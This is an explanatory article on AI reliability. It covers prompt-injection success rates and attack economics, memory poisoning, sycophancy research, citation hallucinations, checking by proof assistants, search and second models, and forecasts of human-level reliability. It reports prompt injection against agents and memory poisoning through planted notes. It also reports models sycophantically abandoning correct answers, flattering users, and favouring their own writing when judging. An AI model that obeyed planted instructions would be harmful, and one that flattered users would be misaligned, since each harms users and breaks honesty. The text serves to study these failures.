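| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
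| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder suggested that the company may have solved the problem for browsers, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that. Even if they were typical of real attacks, a true success rate of 2% could still produce no successes in a sample that small.

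A model's resistance to attack in one setting is also a poor guide to its resistance in another. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, an earlier model, in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

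A low failure rate is less reassuring against attackers than it is for ordinary mistakes. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeds about 0.2% of the time, or once in 500. An accountant who misreads one invoice in 500 makes scattered, mostly small errors. But at the same rate, an attacker who sends the same planted email to 100,000 agents could expect about 200 of them to do whatever the attacker wanted. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of the agent first.

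In research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), training AI agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same trick thousands of times, so a developer can't judge a defence by the number of attacks used to develop it.

Companies are still looking for new attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), several AI developers are sponsoring a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for hijacking agents in the products customers use.

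David C recommends limiting the damage. When a model reads something from a stranger, it should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger. An agent that summarises incoming email then couldn't send money, however persuasive the email. But an agent with few powers can do less of the work people want from it.

### Losing track of a conversation

People rarely give a chatbot all the details at once. A user might ask for a program that sorts names, then mention that it should ignore capital letters, and finally that the names are Swedish. Laban and colleagues tested how this affects performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance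 was 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once.

Models did worse because they answered too early. They would fill in the missing details with guesses, write a full answer, and then keep relying on it as the real details arrived. The splitting itself didn't cause the problem, since models did almost as well as normal when they received all the pieces in one message.

The models mainly became less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs were only about 15% worse than when the models received a complete instruction, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice helped little, and models that reason before answering had the same problem. Repeating all the user's earlier requirements partly restored performance. A user can do this by asking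 the model to list everything it has been told, then pasting the list into a new conversation.

Companies have since released several newer generations of models. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software shows that a model can now keep track of a long series of actions. But progress is uneven. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' tests of customer service and reasoning across large documents.

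### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Models also tend to give in when a user disagrees with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

Post-training is a likely cause, because if human raters prefer answers that agree with them, reinforcement learning teaches the model to agree. Bengio and colleagues describe a related experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing people that the models' answers were right, without making those answers right more often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down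 ratings.

A model that never changed its answers when challenged would be no better, because users are sometimes right. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

Backing down when a user objects does more harm as models become more accurate. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and a user doubts every answer. If the model backs down half the time, whether or not it was right, it abandons 45 correct answers and can fix at most five wrong ones. To do better, it has to distinguish good objections from bad ones, which requires it to roughly estimate how likely its own answer is to be right.

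In a sign of improvement, leading chatbots held firm against the voting-machine theories before the 2026 midterms, but a well-documented falsehood is easier to resist than a patient's confident mistake about an obscure drug.

### Corrections that don't last

A new bookkeeper who learns that one client pays in Swiss francs will usually remember it next month. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can use a correction only while the correction is in the text it is given. The mistake may return when the user starts a new conversation.

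Training the model on every correction is risky because changing the weights to store one fact can damage others. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small neural network. They taught it to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Frequent updates would also make testing harder, because the model would keep changing after the developer tested it.

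Several researchers and writers consider this a central obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pink and colleagues, whose title calls memory of specific events "the missing piece" for long-running agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from their failures and make small improvements with practice, and that models don't improve this way. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), and GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories.

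Most attempts to give models memory don't change their weights. Instead, software saves notes and later gives the model the relevant ones. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can achieve within one task. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements.

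Notes are less dependable over months of work. The agent has to record the correction, find it at the right moment and follow it. If each step works 95% of the time, all three work about 86% of the time, so the corrected mistake would return in roughly one case in seven. The notes also pile up, and some go out of date. If the client switches to euros, the old note starts causing errors.

Other researchers are trying to make the network itself learn continuously. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) describes an experimental model called Hope. Some parts of it change quickly to absorb new information, while others change slowly to preserve old knowledge. For products already in use, companies can build corrections into the next model they train. That fixes the mistake for everyone, but it may take months, and a company is unlikely to train a model on one client's choice of currency.

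Stored memory also gives attackers a new target. A prompt injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a false note can stay in an assistant's memory and influence its advice weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes security specialists who warn that an ordinary email or web page could plant such a note. A company's usual defences might miss the attack because it needs neither malware nor a stolen password. So far, most demonstrations have come from security researchers, not criminals.

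## How far can search, proof checkers and human review make up for errors?

A model that makes mistakes can still produce reliable work if something else catches them. Proof checkers catch practically every error in a mathematical proof, but few other tasks have a check that strong. Web search greatly reduces invented sources, yet models still make many claims that the real sources they cite don't support. Other models used as checkers often share the first model's mistakes, and human reviewers may read less closely as errors become rarer.

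### An unreliable model with a reliable checker

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that a language model need not be reliable if something reliable checks its work. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes models as very good at generating ideas, with no guarantee that any of them are right. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) sets out the design he favours, in which the model proposes a plan and separate programs or human experts look for faults in it. They describe any they find to the model, which proposes another plan, and this repeats until a plan passes.

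Kambhampati doubted that models could plan or check their own work. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the case for an outside check doesn't depend on whether he was right.

How well this works depends on both the model and the checker. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is:

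*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Wrong answers the checker lets through | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 50% | Model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |

With a perfect checker, even a model that is right one time in ten gives only right answers, though it may need many attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of finding a right answer within 50. If the checker lets through a tenth of wrong answers, almost half of the answers it accepts from this model are wrong. A weak checker is therefore more useful when the model is more accurate.

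### How Lean checks a proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes very close to the top row. Claude can make mistakes, like any language model, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out, but Lean checks every deduction. Each step of a Lean proof has a justification, such as an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small part of the software, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows and rejects the proof if any doesn't.

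For example, to prove that two even numbers have an even sum, an author could write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). A basic theorem of arithmetic justifies that last step. If the author wrote the sum as 2*ab* instead, no theorem would justify it, and the kernel would reject the proof however convincing the explanation was.

The kernel is also software, so it could have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Several of these checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*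 (2026).

Checking the result was far quicker than finding it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, while the checker con-leche accepted the result in just over three minutes and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

A kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. It would accept a flawless proof of an easier statement labelled "Riemann hypothesis", or a proof that assumed the hypothesis at the start. People have to rule these out. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before the proof existed. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the verifiers checked that this statement was correct and that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician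 at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet. This is the best evidence for Kambhampati's position, because mathematicians could trust the result without trusting Claude or following its reasoning.

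### Questions without a proof checker

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what follows from what. Most everyday questions don't have such rules. The date when voter registration closes in Michigan can't be derived from axioms, so a program can check it only against a record that someone keeps up to date. If a tenant asks whether a lease is fair, nobody can write an exact statement for a program to prove.

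Many tasks have a partial check. Running a program usually exposes a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it won't show that the program applies last year's tax rate unless someone has written a test for that.

Simple automated checks could catch almost three-quarters of the AI errors identified in one analysis of court filings. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the legal documents company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 such errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 20% were false quotations, and 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases. With complete court records, a program could find the first group by looking up each case and the second by searching the judge's opinion for the quoted words. Someone has to read and understand the case to find the rest.

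The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that these tools can catch many mistakes, but also mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client. A brief can contain such an argument even when it cites every case correctly.

### What web search fixes

Search works very well for short factual questions. With search, a reasoning version of GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because some of its questions are faulty. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

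A judging program takes up to five claims from each response and opens their sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the whole response fails if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist. This table shows the hallucination rates of two models that the researchers tested both ways.

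| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but its effect varied widely by subject. Search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming.

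Fan and colleagues report that, for research papers, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

Judging by these figures, search made the remaining errors harder to find. Without search, 46% of the failed claims had a false reference, so a reader could have caught them by looking up the source. With search, the share fell to 24%. The other three-quarters cited a real paper, so a reader would have to open it to find the problem.

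One cause is that models often found a paper but couldn't open the PDF, so they couldn't confirm the details they attributed to it. GPT-5.2 had more unsupported claims than Claude, probably because it cited more research papers and fewer encyclopaedia pages. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the false references in a first response appeared again later in the same conversation.

The 30% average shouldn't be read as Opus 4.5's error rate in normal use, because the researchers chose difficult subjects, including little-cited papers, and a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong source for it. In a check of just over 120 claims, the judging program also agreed with human readers only 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

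Legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature* in November 2026, in which researchers repeated well-known tests of 50 model behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited an academic source that doesn't exist. But search had already removed most of those errors for Opus 4.5, and a model that cites only real papers can still misreport them.

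### Asking a second model

A company can also have one model check another's work, or ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. As with repeated runs of one model, voting works well only if the models make their mistakes independently.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on public leaderboards and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A customer who checks one company's model against another's may therefore be getting a much less independent second opinion than it seems.

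Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement would happen by chance because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, but the shared errors had a large effect on voting. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

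On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting often failed to select its answer. This was a hard test for voting because the weakest models counted as much as the strongest. A vote among the best three might have done better, but a customer would need to know in advance which three to use.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models attempted more than 12,000 questions with ten options each, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option on each question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer key, since an option that all 37 models chose could be correct.

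A second model is still useful for finding doubtful answers. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 of the same 100 questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one question. A company that sends every disagreement to a person would send about 18 questions, and at most one error would remain. Now suppose both models are wrong on five questions and give the same wrong answer to 87% of those. The company would send about 11 questions, and four or five errors would remain.

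A model may also be a poor judge of its own writing. In the analysis that UA.News describes, newer models favoured their own texts over those by people or other models even more strongly than older models did.

### People as reviewers

A Louisiana lawyer relied on a model to correct its own errors after a person had found them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk spotted invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI.

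Several careful reviewers can miss the same error. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used an AI app to polish a scientific paper, and the app inserted a reference to a study that doesn't exist. The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Topaz then led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team found 4,046 references whose titles didn't appear in any of four large databases. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The researchers suspect language models but don't rule out other causes, such as businesses that mass-produce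 fake papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Peer reviewers understandably don't look for these references, because they would rarely find one. At the early 2026 rate, a reviewer who looked up every reference would find about one fake in every 176 papers. An average paper in the audit has about 39 references, so finding that one fake would take almost 7,000 searches. The audit shows that a program can do this job with much less effort.

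### Why people miss rare errors

People tend to watch a machine less closely when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. This can reduce the benefit of a better model. In a hypothetical case, an employee reviews 1,000 documents written by an old model and then 1,000 written by a new one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with an error | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
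| Share of errors the reviewer misses | One-fifth | Three-fifths |
| Errors caught | 80 | 8 |
| Errors left | 20 (2%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| Documents read per error caught | 12.5 | 125 |

The new model makes 80% fewer errors, but the finished work contains only 40% fewer. The reviewer used to find a mistake about every dozen documents, which was a reason to keep looking, but now has to read ten times as much to find one and may be tempted to skim.

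If the company stops reviewing, all 20 of the new model's errors remain, the same number as with the old model and an attentive reviewer. The company would save the reviewer's salary, but its customers would see no improvement.

The remaining errors may also be subtler. If a model stops inventing papers but still misreports real ones, an equally careful reviewer will miss a larger share of its errors. A company could measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the work they check and counting how many they catch.

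### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712.

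The total is still growing, but new cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a rate of about 200 for the full quarter. Lawyers were probably using AI more during this time. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline and doesn't consider the number of cases large.

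The true number of filings with invented material is certainly higher. Reason's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that judges and opponents probably miss many inventions, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find online. The count is also a poor measure of how well lawyers review AI's work, because 60% of the American cases that LawDistrict examined involved people without a lawyer.

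Part of the decline could come from a shift from invented cases to real cases described wrongly. A judge who searches for an invented case will find nothing and become suspicious, but has to read a real case to learn that the filing misdescribes it.

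## How far off do experts think human-level reliability is?

Few experts have predicted when AI will reach human-level reliability. Those who predicted a quick end to hallucination were wrong, while most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been too cautious. Extending recent trends can give an estimate of about two years or more than a decade, depending on the trend and the method used to extend it.

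### What AI researchers said in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 experienced researchers led the work, and 475 people answered a survey of the society's community. About 60% of those who answered the questions on factuality and trustworthiness disagreed that researchers would soon solve either problem (AAAI, 2025).

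Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so they were not typical of the people who build leading models. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. University researchers have less commercial reason to be optimistic, but they know less about models that companies haven't released.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share for factuality was between these, the 60% represents roughly 90 to 160 people.

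The word "soon" is also vague, so someone who expected a solution in 2028 and someone who never expected one could both have disagreed. Most respondents (59%) also thought trustworthiness was ill-defined, which makes it hard to say when anyone will have achieved it.

The panel's main evidence on factuality was soon out of date. In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly without web search, and GPT-5 answered 95% correctly with it.

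But the panel used "factuality" to mean refraining from false statements, and accuracy is not a good measure of that. Gemini 3 Pro still gave false answers to 28% of the questions, so the problem had shrunk less than it appears from the accuracy scores.

The panel's view had changed little by July 2026, when three researchers discussed the chapter in a video. Smith (2026) called false outputs AI's toughest problem when introducing the discussion in *AAAI presidential panel*. Two of the three speakers, Henry Kautz and Oren Etzioni, had been on the original panel, so this is weak evidence about the field. The discussion also predates Google's release of the Gemini 4 models, which present guesses as facts much less often.

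### Predictions that hallucination would soon end

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought it would take a year and a half or two years to get the hallucination problem "to a much, much better place", after which people would no longer talk about it. He was answering a question from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist, at a university in New Delhi. O'Brien (2023) reported the exchange in an Associated Press article about experts' doubts that anyone could eliminate hallucinations.

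Other optimists made bolder claims. The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus any amount of money that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in 2023 that they would be largely gone by 2025. A former Google researcher made the prediction in the title of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024).

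In November 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that solving AI hallucination was several years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. But fifteen months later he told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating", as The Decoder reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*.

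| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | 2023 | Hallucinations gone | Three months later | Wrong |
| Altman | June 2023 | Much less of a problem, and no longer discussed | December 2024 to June 2025 | First part arguable, second part wrong |
| Suleyman | 2023 | Hallucinations largely gone | 2025 | Wrong |
| Former Google researcher | April 2024 | Hallucinations solvable | April 2025 | No solution by then |
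| Huang | November 2024 | Solution several years away | No date | Still open |
| Huang | February 2026 | Hallucinations already gone | Immediately | Wrong |

Altman can defend the first part of his prediction because he never defined "much better." But in April 2025 OpenAI released o4-mini, which answered about three-quarters of SimpleQA questions wrong. That September, the company's researchers published a paper on why language models hallucinate, so people were still discussing the problem.

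The problem was still unsolved when Suleyman's deadline passed. In November 2025, most models on Artificial Analysis' recall test still gave more wrong answers than right ones. In December, Bloomberg (2025) asked Suleyman about Copilot's agent for booking and shopping, and he replied that it "doesn't always get it right". His safer forecast in *Agents of action*, that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate", came true, as expected.

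Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same month as Huang's second statement, and the model answered 22 out of 100 recall questions incorrectly. The Decoder suggests Huang may have meant that hallucinations had become rare enough to overlook. Nvidia also profits when customers believe AI is ready to use.

The most accurate forecasts in O'Brien's article were more modest. Shane Orlick, president of the writing-software company Jasper AI, doubted that the models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving. Emily Bender, the linguist who called the problem unfixable, predicted that the remaining errors would be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. This happened when Claude Opus 4.5 gained web search, as its errors shifted from invented references towards real papers that didn't support its claims. It is still an open question whether Bender is right that nobody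 can fix the problem.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Predictions about AI's abilities have usually been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including forecasts from LEAP, an expert panel he belongs to.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
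| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

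The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Sceptics' predictions were no more accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

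Shorter-range forecasts have sometimes been very good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey on how models would perform by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best score was 72.6%. Their cybersecurity forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting two, and forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether a recent burst of progress would last. Todd says this uncertainty was a major reason for his own underestimates.

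### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made an influential case in an October 2025 interview with Patel that human-level reliability will take a long time. He described progress in reliability as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work.

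Karpathy's main precedent is driverless cars. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. More than a decade later, he still considered it far from finished. The cars were few and expensive to run, and he believed remote staff helped them more than passengers realised. He would call the problem solved when people no longer needed driving licences.

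Karpathy estimated that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years, or one nine every 20 to 30 months. At this pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time today would take three to five years to reach 99.9% and seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. Rabanser and colleagues consider reliability in the range between those two levels necessary for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

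Patel objected that cars are a special case because their mistakes can kill. Karpathy answered that software mistakes can be just as serious, since one faulty line could expose the personal details of millions of people. Agents also work fast and in large numbers. Patel estimated that the average human driver makes one mistake every seven years. At that rate, 1,000 copies of a coding agent working at once would together make a serious mistake every two and a half days.

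Patel also objected that developers of driverless cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding that a person waving at traffic wants it to turn around. Language models already have much of this, so giving them a new kind of job might be more like moving a working driverless car to another city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really have, because they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

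The record of driverless cars since then supports both of them. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, yet California barred them from freeways in November 2026. They surpassed human drivers on one measure and one type of road long before they could replace drivers in general. Agents may similarly match people at processing invoices years before they match them at negotiating contracts.

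Developers may also gain nines faster than Tesla did. Google cut wrong answers on the original AA-Omniscience test from 41 per 100 questions with Gemini 3 Pro to 8 with Gemini 4 Argon. If success means not giving a false answer, that is a gain of 0.7 of a nine in ten months. The comparison with Tesla overstates Google's progress, because Argon often avoids errors by declining to answer, while a car partway across a junction has to keep driving.

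### Does reliability need a different kind of AI?

Karpathy assumes that enough steady work will produce reliable systems. Marcus and Yann LeCun think language models alone won't reach human-level reliability. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In a payroll system, for example, a network could read an employee's message about overtime, and an ordinary program could apply the pay rules, so that the same hours always led to the same pay. Marcus argues that AI won't eliminate white-collar work because too many of those jobs depend on getting the right answer.

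LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions. The AAAI report's chapter on robots makes the related argument that text leaves out everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, such as the fact that a full cup spills when tipped over. It also argues that a system that only reads or watches can't test its beliefs about cause and effect by trying things.

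Many researchers sympathise with this position. In the AAAI survey, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures important for factuality, and 77% rated it important for trustworthiness. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

Still, a researcher can value work on new designs without believing that the current one will fail. Almost as many respondents, 70%, rated external fact-checking tools, which work with existing models, as important. AAAI's members also have a stake in the answer, since many study alternatives to language models. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) called for basic research funding to support many approaches.

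Results since the survey offer some support to both sides. Alpöge and Claude's proof used a neural network to find the argument and a symbolic program to check it, a combination that resembles what Marcus recommends. But it relied on an existing language model and proof checker rather than a new kind of network. Google also greatly reduced hallucinations in models that still learn by predicting text. The present design could therefore be improved more than its critics implied, though nobody has shown that it can reach 99.9% reliability on ordinary work.

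Some leading figures expect AI to need new ideas but aren't sceptical about it in general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in September 2025 that a true AGI wouldn't make simple mistakes on easy questions while excelling at hard ones. He thought AGI was five to ten years away and might require one or two more breakthroughs. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said models generalise far worse than people do. He expected it to take five to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. Both men were describing a broader goal than reliability, and they spoke before the advances of 2026.

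### Longer tasks and faster research

The case for a short wait rests largely on how fast agents are improving. METR's 80% time horizon is the closest thing to an expert-panel forecast of reliability, because an agent must succeed four times out of five. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the 80% figure was about the same for older models. By April 2026, the best 80% horizon had reached three hours, more than six times as long as Opus 4.5's.

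AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

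They based this partly on Anthropic's own index of test results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

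Forecasters had again expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz thinks simple extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, out of concern that the details would help its rivals. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

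Doubling the pace of research may not double the pace at which models become reliable. METR warned that the index could overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems and reward it automatically because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but no such test can show whether a meeting summary left out an important remark.

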